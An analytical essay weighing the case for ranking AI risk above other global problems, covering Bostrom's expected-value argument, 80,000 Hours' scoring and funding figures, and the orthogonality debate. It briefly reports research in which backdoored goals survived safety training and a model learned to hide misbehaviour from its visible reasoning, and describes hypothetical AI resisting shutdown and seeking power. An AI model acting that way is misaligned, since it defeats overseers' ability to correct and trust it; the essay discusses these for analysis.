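# Evaluating the arguments for putting AI risk first among global problems

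## What an argument for putting AI risk first has to show

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. Many people who study that risk think artificial intelligence (AI) is one of its main sources. They usually worry about misaligned AI, a system whose goals or behaviour depart from what its makers intended because its objectives are wrong. Some, including a few large donors, also think that reducing the risk from AI is the most pressing problem in the world, ahead of pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and extreme poverty.

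The claim that AI risk should come first ranks it against other problems, so it needs more support than the claim that AI is dangerous. Someone can think AI quite dangerous and still think an extra million dollars would do more good elsewhere. People who defend the ranking mostly draw on philosophical work on the value of the long-run future and on a method for comparing problems that developed within effective altruism. Members of this movement try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

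### Existential risk as a global priority

The best-known version of the philosophical case is Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). His definition of existential risk covers extinction, but also futures in which humanity survives and never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in an irreparably flawed way, or reaches it and then ruins what it has. A future in which AI leaves humanity with no control over its own affairs could therefore count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody dies.

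Bostrom uses a thought experiment from Derek Parfit to explain why such a catastrophe would be so much worse than an ordinary disaster. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He supposed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater, because only the war that kills everyone prevents all later generations from existing.

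Bostrom then estimates the value of reducing existential risk. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, that makes 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Lowering the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, would then have an expected value of 10^8 (100 million) lives. (Expected value is the value of each possible outcome, weighted by its probability, added up.) The figures become vastly larger if they include space settlement or minds running on computers.

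The calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that their values add up, and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs and whether or not the person already exists. Bostrom states these assumptions but does not defend them. The calculation also takes the cut in risk as given. The size of the future has no bearing on whether any actual grant or career reduces the risk by even a millionth of a percentage point.

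### The three factors

A donor or job-seeker wants to know how much good one more dollar or one more year of work would do on each problem. For most problems, nobody can estimate that directly. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, first broke the question into three parts. Owen Cotton-Barratt, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on the mathematics in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). Robert Wiblin set out a quantified version in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, first published in April 2016 by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice.

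The parts are scale, tractability (80,000 Hours' word is "solvability") and neglectedness. Scale is how much good it would do to solve the problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in resources would solve; in practice 80,000 Hours asks what fraction of the remaining problem would go away if direct effort doubled. Neglectedness is how few resources the problem already gets, and so how large an increase one extra dollar represents in proportion. Written as fractions they look like this:

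good done / extra dollar = (good done / share of problem solved) × (share solved / proportional increase in resources) × (proportional increase in resources / extra dollar)

"Share solved" and "proportional increase in resources" each appear once on the top and once on the bottom, so they cancel, leaving good done per extra dollar. In a 2016 talk, Cotton-Barratt conceded that the factorisation is mathematically trivial, but defended it because people find the pieces easier to measure and interpret than the whole. The middle term is what economists call an elasticity, a ratio of one proportional change to another, and the last term is one divided by the total work already going on.

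A made-up case shows how the factors trade off.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the problem does | 1,000 units | 100 units |
| Current funding | $10 million | $100 million |
| Share solved by a doubling of funds | 1% | 10% |
| Harm removed by that doubling | 10 units | 10 units |
| Cost of the doubling | $10 million | $100 million |
| Harm removed per extra $1 million | 1 unit | 0.1 unit |

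A is ten times as large and ten times as neglected as B, while B is ten times as tractable. Doubling the spending on either problem removes 10 units of harm, but doing so for A costs a tenth as much, so money does ten times as much good there. Somebody who looked only at tractability might well choose B.

80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much, so that it can add the scores instead of multiplying the factors. A would come out two points ahead of B. The organisation says it is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is four points or more, a factor of a hundred. It regards gaps of three points or less as close calls, so A's tenfold lead would be a weak result by that standard.

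The lead is also temporary. Suppose each further doubling of A's money solves about another 1 per cent of the problem, as roughly happens if returns diminish logarithmically, which 80,000 Hours thinks is most likely. By the time A's funding has grown to $100 million, the next doubling costs as much as B's and removes about as much harm, so extra money does about as much good on either problem. Cotton-Barratt therefore distinguishes absolute priority (how much the world should spend on a problem in total) from marginal priority (what a bit more spending would do now). Climate change might deserve enormous total spending and still be a poor use of the next dollar, because so many people already work on it. "AI risk comes first" is normally a claim about marginal priority, so it can stop being true as money and staff arrive.

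### Where the estimates are soft

Neglectedness is the easiest of the three to measure, and funding gaps can be wide. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about a hundred times as much research money, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection*. That is about twelve times as much per death. But low spending is a reason to prioritize a problem only if others have passed it over for bad reasons. They may instead have looked at it and found nothing useful to do.

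Tractability is usually the hardest factor to estimate because it requires a forecast. For malaria, one can look at what past spending achieved. For problems that need new research, 80,000 Hours relies on judgement, ideally with a survey of experts, and scores a 10 per cent chance of solving the whole problem the same as a certain 10 per cent reduction. AI risk is mostly a problem of this sort. Coefficient Giving now gives tractability somewhat less weight than it once did and scale significantly more, because fields that look hopeless sometimes become tractable a few years later. That is a reasonable lesson from experience, but it offers little help in predicting which fields will change.

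Assessing scale involves values, because comparing extinction with disease requires weighing one against the other. 80,000 Hours' scoring table puts a 1 per cent reduction in the risk of extinction on the same row as a billion extra years of healthy life every year. The organisation calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain and very sensitive to a person's worldview. AI risk headed its list in 2016 by this method, as Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* records. Anyone who wants to check that result has to check the weighting as well as the facts about AI.

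How broadly each problem is defined can also bias a comparison. "Combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health" because malaria is one of the more promising parts of global health. A fair comparison uses problems of similar breadth and defines each problem the same way when estimating its scale and when counting the money spent on it.

### Valid, sound and merely probable

The three factors organise the estimates, and we can use logic to test whether the estimates, once granted, support the conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives the example that all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid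 but unsound, because its premises are false. An invalid argument is harder to spot when its premises and conclusion are true. "All popes live in the Vatican; John Paul II lives in the Vatican; so John Paul II is a pope" had true premises and a true conclusion while he held the office, but it is invalid because a gardener could live there too.

A bad argument can have a true conclusion, so finding a flaw in someone's case for putting AI risk first does not show that the ranking is wrong. People arguing informally also leave premises out. When a step does not follow, it helps to find the missing premise that would make it follow, and then ask whether anyone should believe it.

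Hardly any premise about future technology is certain, so an argument's validity alone doesn't settle how confident to be in its conclusion. The premises of a deductive argument are supposed to guarantee the conclusion, while those of an inductive argument only make it likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* gives the example of a thousand white swans as grounds for thinking that all swans are white. A valid argument with uncertain premises falls between these cases. Adams and Levine's *On the uncertainties transmitted from premises to conclusions in deductive inferences* (1975) defines the uncertainty of a claim as the probability that it is false, and states a theorem that the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises.

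An argument with many premises can leave a good deal of doubt about its conclusion even if each premise is plausible. If a valid argument has five premises, each 90 per cent likely, their uncertainties add up to 50 per cent, so the conclusion is only guaranteed to be at least 50 per cent likely. If the premises are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, and that becomes the minimum. The conclusion may be likelier than the minimum, because it could be true for some other reason.

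A premise can also state a probability, as in "There is at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe". A deductive argument can contain this premise, and somebody might believe the premise with high or low confidence. It helps to distinguish that confidence from the 5 per cent itself.

### A template, and two steps that people skip

Most cases for the ranking, long or short, fit this pattern:

1. AI may cause an existential catastrophe.
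2. That catastrophe would be very bad.
3. Extra work lowers the chance of it.
4. Few people do that work.
5. Other problems offer less good per unit of effort.

So reducing AI risk comes first.

If "comes first" means that an extra unit of effort does the most good when directed at AI risk, the argument is valid, but that shows little because the fifth line nearly restates the conclusion. The other lines support only half of the fifth, because they cover the scale, tractability and neglectedness of AI risk but not those of the other problems.

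The argument fails without the fifth line, because the other four also hold for asteroids. An asteroid could wipe out humanity, which would be very bad. Searching the sky would lower the chance, and few people do it. But two problems cannot both come first. Hardly anybody ranks asteroids first, because Bostrom and others judge extinction from natural causes extremely unlikely within a century. On the 80,000 Hours scale table, identifying every risky asteroid scores 4 out of 16, while eliminating the risk of both nuclear war and pandemics scores 16. That 12-point gap represents a millionfold difference in scale.

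The argument fails for asteroids at the step from "possible" to "likely enough", which is one of the two steps that writers on AI risk most often skip. A claim that something "may" happen is true whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten. Suppose, for illustration, that $100 million of research would remove a hundredth of whatever extinction risk AI poses. If the risk is 10 per cent, the money buys a tenth of a percentage point. Counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive, that is an expected eight million lives, at about $12 each. If the risk is one in a million, the same money buys an expected 80 lives at more than $1 million each, which is not unusually good value. On Bostrom's count of future people, even that reduction is worth 100 million lives. How likely is "likely enough" therefore depends on whom one counts, so the argument needs to state both the probability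 and whose lives it includes.

Arguments for putting AI risk first also often omit the step from "important" to "more important than the alternatives". Bostrom says that if work on existential safety does many orders of magnitude more expected good than other contributions, people would do well to concentrate on it. Even if that is true, his argument supports prioritising existential risks as a class. An engineered pandemic that ended humanity would destroy the same future as a misaligned AI system that did so. Since the same 10^16 lives are at stake in both cases, the ranking depends on how probable each catastrophe is, how much extra work would help and how many people already do it.

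When AI risk is compared with problems such as global health, the size of the future does not cancel out as neatly, but it does not settle the comparison either. Bostrom argues that saving a billion lives would also raise or lower the total amount of existential risk, and that this effect almost certainly matters more than the lives themselves. He does not say whether the risk would rise or fall. 80,000 Hours gives a related reason for not believing its own scores when they imply that one problem is 10,000 times as pressing as another: the future is unpredictable enough that work on a seemingly minor problem may help in ways nobody foresaw.

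## The 80,000 Hours case for ranking AI risk first

According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from 2026, the charity's first list of problems, in 2014, had global catastrophic risks in third place. AI took the top position in 2016, the year a neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than people had expected. The fullest statement of the argument is now 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, a problem profile from 2025. It has five claims:

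1. People will probably build advanced AI systems with long-term goals, because systems that can carry out long and complex plans would be worth so much money.
2. Such systems may seek power, since power helps with almost any goal, and may try to disempower humanity in the process.
3. They could succeed, and humanity would then have lost control of its future for good, even if people survived.
4. People may build them without enough safeguards, either because the systems look safe or because competitors are close behind.
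5. Work on the problem is neglected and tractable.

The claims about goals, power and safeguards are about how dangerous AI is. The case for ranking AI risk first also depends on the claim that the problem is neglected and tractable, which 80,000 Hours supports with a few staffing figures, a survey and a long list of research and policy ideas.

### How the ranking has changed

80,000 Hours scored ten problem areas in 2016 and rated AI risk over a thousand times as promising as health in poor countries, which came last. That is a lead of more than six points on the charity's logarithmic scale, well above the four it asks for. The only other areas it fully recommended were promoting effective altruism and research into which problems deserve priority.

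80,000 Hours removed both of those from its list in June 2025 because, according to *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*, "meta" work of this kind is hard to rank against the problems it is supposed to help with. The same revision made nuclear weapons part of great power conflict and merged several separate categories into a single ranking. It also added a new entry near the top, AI-enabled power grabs, meaning the use of AI by a small group of people to take and keep extraordinary power. Until then, the AI entry had mostly concerned systems whose goals conflict with human interests. 80,000 Hours thought that working on power grabs might be even more important than working on AI takeover, partly because so few people were doing it. It also called its focus on AI a "significant bet" and named factory farming and global health as problems that might prove more promising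 if AI progress stalled or AI turned out to be less risky.

Small Wars Journal (January 2026), a site about security and conflict, reproduced the resulting list. Power-seeking AI came first, followed by extreme power concentration, engineered pandemics, emerging challenges, great power conflict, factory farming, wild animal suffering, global health and climate change.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, wrote the 2026 guide and also published it as *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*. He ranks loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics as the top three problems, and describes them as nearly tied. Readers therefore get clear advice if they are choosing between AI and climate change, but almost none if they are choosing between AI and pandemics. Todd adds that an excellent opening on a second-tier problem is better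 than a mediocre one on a top problem.

The claimed margin over health has shrunk as well. Todd now thinks work on AI risk is "plausibly" 100 times as valuable as work on one of the best global health programmes. He starts with neglectedness. If the two problems were equally large, AI received 1 per cent as much money, and each doubling of money solved the same share of either problem, then extra work on AI would do about 100 times as much good. He then says that AI's greater scale should raise the figure, while its lower tractability and a general suspicion of very large differences should lower it. His final figure of 100 is a judgement about how these considerations balance, and it depends heavily on the 1 per cent figure.

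### Is the work still neglected?

In 2022 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people worked on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. In 2025 Stephen McAleese counted around 1,100, of whom about 600 did technical research. 80,000 Hours thinks his count is too low, because it covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks. It compares this with the Nature Conservancy, an environmental charity with 3,000 to 4,000 employees. The field is still small compared with climate change or global health, which by Todd's count employ millions of people, but it may be ten times as large as it was in 2022.

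Todd's figures for money differ more widely. The table adds factory farming, which his chart leaves out, and what each number covers.

| Problem | Yearly spending | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare in the United States | $1.7 trillion | Federal, state and local government |
| Climate change | $100 billion | Government and grants only; all climate finance comes to about $1.6 trillion |
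| Catastrophic pandemics | $10 billion | Top of an estimated range of $1–10 billion; spending on all disease outbreaks is about $130 billion |
| AI alignment and control | $1 billion | An upper estimate of government and grant money |
| Factory farming | $0.4 billion | Philanthropy only |

The figure in the pandemic row depends heavily on what one counts. Most of the $130 billion pays for things that would not help against a novel engineered disease, such as vaccines for known diseases, so Todd discounts it steeply. He thinks under $100 million goes to the measures that would help most. A fair comparison would apply the same test to AI safety spending, but nobody seems to have done that.

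Funding for AI safety has also grown quickly since he wrote. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what the main donors gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. Its publisher, Manifund, is a platform that makes grants in the field itself.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
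| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| Total | about $566 million | about $1.85 billion |

The 2026 total is probably too high. Some money is counted twice, because these funders give to and through one another. Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks in general. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess. In June 2026 the foundation said it was finalising over $130 million in "AI resilience" grants, a category that also includes biological threats and AI's effects on young people, but by November it had not published a list of the grants. Even if reduced by a third, the total would have doubled in a year and would exceed what Todd called an upper estimate.

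These sums leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety research, and neither Todd nor Manifund gives a figure for it. Government spending is almost as hard to determine. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, one of the programmes in the bulletin, is a pooled fund of over £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft as well as charities, and it does not publish each backer's share. Headcounts allow a rough check. Assuming that 3,000 people work on major AI risks and that each costs $500,000 a year in pay and computing, the whole effort costs $1.5 billion a year. That would be consistent with total spending of a few billion dollars a year at most, compared with the hundreds of billions that companies invest each year in making AI more powerful.

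People who call AI safety neglected often cite that last contrast, but it doesn't measure neglectedness. Some years ago, in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, 80,000 Hours decided to count only resources that people allocate with the intention of solving a problem. Money that makes AI more powerful may make the problem larger or more urgent, so it belongs under scale. The rule also excludes work that companies do for commercial reasons and that happens to make their systems safer, which could be a serious omission. Customers don't want a household robot that tries to disempower its owner, so the market might pay for a good part of the solution without donors. 80,000 Hours replies that a system able to hide its aims would look like a good product, and that companies racing to release new models might not find out in time. If that is right, commercial effort will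 fix the faults customers notice but leave the hidden ones that worry donors.

Funding for AI safety grew a little over threefold between 2025 and 2026. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar is now worth a bit under a third as much, which lowers AI's score by one point on the charity's own scale. A tenfold increase in people since 2022 would lower it by two points from the standpoint of a new recruit. Either drop is enough to change AI's rank relative to pandemics, which score nearly the same, but would leave most of its six-point lead over global health. At $1.85 billion, funding for AI safety is already within the estimated range for work on catastrophic pandemics, and is more than four times what the philanthropic campaign against factory farming receives.

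Far more money may be coming. In January 2026 all seven co-founders of Anthropic promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, the Slovenian newspaper Delo reported. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion, according to the technology site TNW. Giving away a tenth of that each year would come to about $37 billion. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, used a similar annual figure in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations.

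These are projections from company valuations, and much of the money will go elsewhere. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026) reported in March that the foundation had promised to grant $1 billion within a year, but that sum covers all its causes. If a tenth of the $37 billion reached AI safety, it would triple the 2026 total and take another point off AI's score. But rival problems would become less neglected too. Delo reports that the cost of saving one more child's life could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more as new donors use up the cheapest opportunities. That threefold rise would also take one point off global health's score, so AI's lead over it might not change.

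Funding within AI safety is very uneven. Coefficient Giving supplied over 70 per cent of the 2025 total and expects to supply over half in 2026. It finds most of its grantees through its own research, so a project it does not favour has few other sources of funding. Todd estimates that tens of people work directly on AI-enabled concentration of power, and that only a handful study how to treat AI systems that might be conscious. TNW also warns that if the people who scrutinise AI companies live on donations of AI company shares, their funding will rise and fall with the companies' value. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient donates the shares it acquires in AI and biosecurity firms to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep its policy grants independent.

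A field can also be short of people without being short of money. In September 2026 Coefficient invited founders to start new AI safety organisations and offered them anything from $200,000 to more than $200 million, so it seems to have more money than good projects to spend it on. If so, an extra donor adds less than you would expect from the totals, and a capable founder adds more. The claim that AI safety is neglected is well supported when the comparison is with climate change, welfare or global health, and some of its smaller branches are neglected compared with nearly anything. But neglect has become a weak reason to give the next dollar to the field in general rather than to pandemic prevention.

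### Would more work lower the risk?

Work on some rival problems has produced measurable results. Annual deaths from diarrhoea have fallen by about 3 million over five decades, largely thanks to oral rehydration therapy, a cheap mixture of water, sugar and salts. Campaigners spent around $85 million over ten years persuading companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and Todd says this has kept about a billion birds out of cages, at under ten cents each. Nobody can count AI takeovers that did not happen, and Todd accepts that progress on AI is much harder to judge than progress on health, pandemics or farming. He also accepts that people in the field disagree radically about what to do.

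Supporters can show that others took up their ideas. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards the kinds of answers people rate highly, now shapes most leading AI systems. Anthropic trains its models against a written set of principles, and several companies have policies for testing dangerous abilities before release. Todd also points to careers such as that of Neel Nanda, whom 80,000 Hours advised as an undergraduate and who went on to lead a team at Google DeepMind that studies how models work internally. But the notes to the 80,000 Hours profile cite an essay by Nanda himself for a pessimistic view of whether such research will catch a deceptive AI. The growth of the research field is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the risk has fallen.

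Much of the research has shown that existing methods fail. Anthropic researchers gave models simple malicious goals and found that the goals could survive standard safety training. OpenAI researchers penalised a model for thinking about misbehaviour in its visible reasoning, and the model learned to hide such thoughts while still misbehaving. Discovering these failures in experiments is better than discovering them through accidents, and a field that had found none would be more worrying. Still, the results are evidence about how hard the problem is, and a donor can't use them to estimate how much of it another $100 million would solve.

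Some safety work may have made things worse. Human feedback is again the main example. It made chatbots better at following people's wishes, which made them safer in some ways but also much more useful, and so more profitable to develop. Companies would probably have adopted something like it eventually because customers wanted it. On that view, the researchers who introduced it sooner gained some safety early, but they also sped up progress towards dangerous systems and left less time to prepare for them. 80,000 Hours acknowledges the concern and replies that it applies to some approaches far more than to others. That seems right, but the overall case for tractability then depends on the average effect of projects that help and projects that may do harm, and nobody has worked out that average.

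Expert opinion does not settle how tractable AI risk is either. In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, 70 per cent of AI researchers wanted their field to give safety research more priority. A majority also called alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, harder or much harder than other problems in AI. Both answers are compatible with high tractability, because the early steps on a hard problem can still be cheap. But the survey compared alignment only with other problems in AI, while a donor choosing among global problems needs to compare it with problems such as malaria.

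Todd offers one of the few numerical estimates of tractability. He finds it plausible that 10,000 determined people could lower the risk from AI by one percentage point. Adding them to 3,000 people already at work would double the field about twice. If the total risk is 10 per cent, one point is a tenth of the problem, so each doubling would solve roughly 5 per cent of it. In *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, 80,000 Hours assumes that a doubling removes 10 to 100 per cent of the damage where progress is easy and 1 per cent where it is slow. Todd's guess falls between the two, but he does not explain how he arrived at it.

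Another difficulty is that the reasons for thinking AI very dangerous are often also reasons for thinking that research won't help. If advanced systems will hide their goals, defeat every test and be built in a race that nobody can stop, the risk is high but extra effort may achieve little. If they will be easy to steer, AI companies will manage to steer them without donors' help. Extra research helps most between these extremes, where a solution exists but won't be found without extra effort.

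Two people can therefore agree on the risk but disagree about how much the work is worth. Suppose both put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent. One thinks 9 percentage points of that come from scenarios where nothing could have helped and 1 point from scenarios where research makes a difference. The other thinks the reverse. If doubling the research removes a tenth of the risk that research can affect, the first person expects it to cut the total risk by 0.1 points and the second expects 0.9. Their estimates of the benefit differ ninefold, so a high risk estimate alone does not show that the work is cost-effective.

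80,000 Hours answers that one would have to think the problem extremely difficult before it made sense to do nothing about the risk. That is a reasonable answer to someone who would otherwise do nothing, but it is less persuasive to someone who would otherwise work on pandemics. Todd describes pandemics as an unusually solvable problem and names specific measures: sequencing waste water to spot new diseases, stockpiling protective equipment, and sterilising indoor air with ultraviolet light. His better reply is that even failed research is useful, because finding out early that alignment is unsolvable would give people stronger grounds for pausing AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who think the problem is close to impossible with current methods, want development stopped for that reason. But tractability would then depend on getting companies and governments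 to stop, and the odds of that are no easier to estimate.

### Objections to the scoring

Critics of the method object that a single score hides how little anyone knows. Suppose the error in each of the three factors has a standard deviation of one power of ten, so that any estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low. Suppose also that the errors are independent and follow a bell curve. The gap between two problems' totals then has a standard deviation of √6, or about 2.4 powers of ten. A thousandfold lead would put the two problems in the right order about 89 per cent of the time. A threefold lead would do so about 58 per cent of the time, which is only slightly better than chance.

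The problem ranked first is also more likely to be overestimated than it looks. When estimates are this noisy, it probably ranks first partly because errors happened to raise its score, and better evidence would tend to bring that score closer to the others. Todd gives this effect, known as regression to the mean, as a reason for settling on a multiple of only 100. 80,000 Hours also labels its list of problems a "best guess" and notes that there are many reasonable ways to disagree. Even very rough estimates can separate problems that differ a thousandfold, so the scores are still useful, but they shouldn't be expected to settle the order of the top three.

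The figures also describe whole fields, while a donor needs to know what the next dollar would achieve. The first million spent on a problem may have funded much better work than the latest million. 80,000 Hours accounts for this by assuming logarithmic returns, a sensible default for a mature field. Returns in a young field may follow a different pattern, because an early grant can train the people who make later grants useful, or because several projects may all depend on the same few experts.

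The comparisons must also be like for like. Todd's claim that global health beats social programmes in rich countries by a factor of 100 compares one of the best health programmes with a typical domestic one. He says in a note that comparing the best of each gives a factor of more like 20. The further factor of 100 for AI compares work on AI risks in general with those same excellent health programmes, so it may not apply to a poor AI safety project.

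The last objection is that the ranking compares categories of different breadth, since AI is a general-purpose technology and nuclear weapons are one kind of weapon. Broadening a category can only add to the risk it covers. The danger from computers is at least as great as the danger from AI, since AI runs on computers, yet nobody concludes that computer safety should rank first. AI would also do its damage mostly by particular routes, and the ones 80,000 Hours describes for AI systems overpowering humanity include biological weapons and the seizure of automated weapons systems. If somebody caused a catastrophe by using a chatbot to design a virus, it could be classed under either AI or engineered pandemics, and someone compiling the list carelessly would count it under both.

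One reply is that a broader category includes more spending as well as more risk. If "AI" covers ten times the danger and also ten times the money, the extra danger gives it no advantage per dollar. But 80,000 Hours does not always count risk and resources for the same set of problems. Its profile is about power-seeking AI, but its evidence on the size of the risk includes Grace's finding that the median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome from AI of any kind. Its estimate of a few thousand staff also includes people who work on other AI risks. The funding totals have the same problem, since the OpenAI Foundation classes defences against biological threats as AI work.

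80,000 Hours has partly met the objection by splitting its AI entry into loss of control and concentration of power, but it has also merged its nuclear weapons entry into great power conflict. A more thorough fix would be to drop the headings and compare particular projects, as the charity evaluator GiveWell does when it estimates how much a health charity spends to save a life. GiveWell can do this because researchers have run trials of bed nets and vitamin supplements. There is no such trial for a project meant to prevent an AI takeover, so estimates of its cost-effectiveness would still depend on someone's judgement of how likely a takeover is and how much the project would help.

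## The argument from superintelligence and whether it is valid

Money and staff are only worth moving to AI risk if AI could in fact take control out of human hands. The classic argument that it could appears in essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky and, at book length, in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, is any mind that far outperforms people in nearly every domain that matters. In outline, the argument goes:

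1. People may one day build an AI system about as intelligent as a person.
2. A far more intelligent system could follow soon afterwards, because the first one could run on more hardware and help to improve its own design.
3. People could not control a system that much more intelligent than themselves.
4. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake.
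5. So superintelligent AI might pursue goals that conflict with human survival, and nobody could stop it.

Step 4 is the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. The stock example is a system whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would seize whatever it could turn into paperclips and resist anyone who tried to switch it off, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. The thesis answers the objection that a machine clever enough to take over the world would know that nobody wanted it to, since knowing this might not change its goals.

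### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the argument to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They accept both premises but think each is true only in a different sense of "intelligence", which would make the argument invalid. Philosophers call this mistake equivocation. Another example is "Banks lend money, and the Thames has two banks, so the Thames has two things that lend money."

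They say the claim about losing control concerns general intelligence, meaning the human kind but more of it, while the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, meaning skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. They then try using one sense throughout.

Suppose "superintelligence" means superhuman general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them on ethical grounds. Someone who grew up wanting only to count grains of sand could come to see that as a waste of a life. A system better than people at nearly everything should be able to do the same, so Müller and Cannon see no reason to think it could keep a goal no matter what the goal was.

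If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, the orthogonality thesis holds, but the loss of control becomes doubtful. Go programs already beat every human player and threaten nobody, because they consider only the board. A dangerous one would have to work out that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon think that a program able to reason beyond the board like this has general intelligence. They argue that if it can work out that killing everyone would improve its chances, it should also be able to work out that some things matter more than winning at Go.

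The mathematician Häggström (2021) gives the fullest reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, arguing that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Understanding people, machines and one's own situation helps with almost any goal, so a system skilled enough at reaching goals in many environments would also have that understanding. On this view, a Go program is harmless because its skill is narrow, and broadening that skill would not give it a conscience.

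Häggström agrees that a superintelligent system could reflect on its final goal. But it would need a standard to decide whether another goal was better, and that standard would be its present goal. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to protect ecosystems instead would choose whichever goal led to more paperclips, which would usually be the one it already had. He allows for exceptions. If a stronger system threatened to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changed its goal, and offered it 10^17 paperclips for agreeing, it would agree, though still for the sake of paperclips.

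He also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true, which Müller and Cannon conflate when they say that some thoughts are "accessible" to a system. More intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. The Go program can consider whether killing everyone would be bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", it will conclude that the claim is false. If "bad" means "causes suffering", it will conclude that the claim is true and carry on, since avoiding suffering isn't one of its goals.

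*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid* invited criticism of the paper on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, and commenters pressed the same point. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an agent can have and leaves open what it can believe about ethics. One commenter noted that people are generally intelligent too, and have kept to goals as different as Hitler's and those of Andrew Wiles, who spent years proving Fermat's last theorem. A less successful counterexample was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that needs more computing power than the universe could supply. AIXI never changes its goal, but as another commenter replied, it can't reason about its goal either.

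Reflection might make a superintelligent system safe if three claims are all true, a combination Häggström calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order". The claims are that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and that learning them compels the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three. Somebody who gave each an even chance, independently of the others, would put the chance that all three are true at one in eight. That should lower their estimate of the risk by at most an eighth, and perhaps by less, because the true morality might not favour keeping people alive. If only pleasure mattered, for example, a perfectly moral system might replace humans with whatever matter feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

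The equivocation charge therefore fails. Broad skill at reaching goals would be enough to escape human control, and such skill can serve terrible goals unless the Tall Order holds. Müller and Cannon have a stronger case when they doubt that a system would keep its final goal fixed. Häggström argues that it would, but he assumes that the system starts with a definite final goal, and he admits that this part of his reasoning is somewhat circular. Still, a system whose goals change as it reflects may be dangerous. Müller and Cannon replied on LessWrong that the results of reflection would not be random, but that doesn't show they would be good.

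The LessWrong exchange exposed another weakness. The authors had meant that superintelligent AI would definitely be out of control. A commenter pointed out that most people who worry about AI believe only that it could be, and the authors conceded that the argument might not need the stronger claim. Weakening the premise to "could" makes it easier to believe, but then the conclusion is only that a catastrophe is possible.

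### From possible goals to probable ones

The orthogonality thesis has the same limitation. If it is true, a superintelligent system's only goal could be to make paperclips or to make humans happy, but the thesis does not establish how likely either goal is. Häggström accepts that the conclusion amounts to a risk above zero, and he bases his own estimate of roughly 10 per cent over the next hundred years on other grounds. So the argument is valid if "poses an existential risk" means "might cause a catastrophe", but it needs another premise about how likely bad goals are to show that AI is a leading threat.

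*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers on AI risk sometimes defend the modest claim that intelligent machines could fail to be moral, then rely on a stronger claim without defending it. If so, they may be giving AI too high a priority. The essay accepts the modest claim as a good answer to anyone who thinks intelligent machines are bound to be moral.

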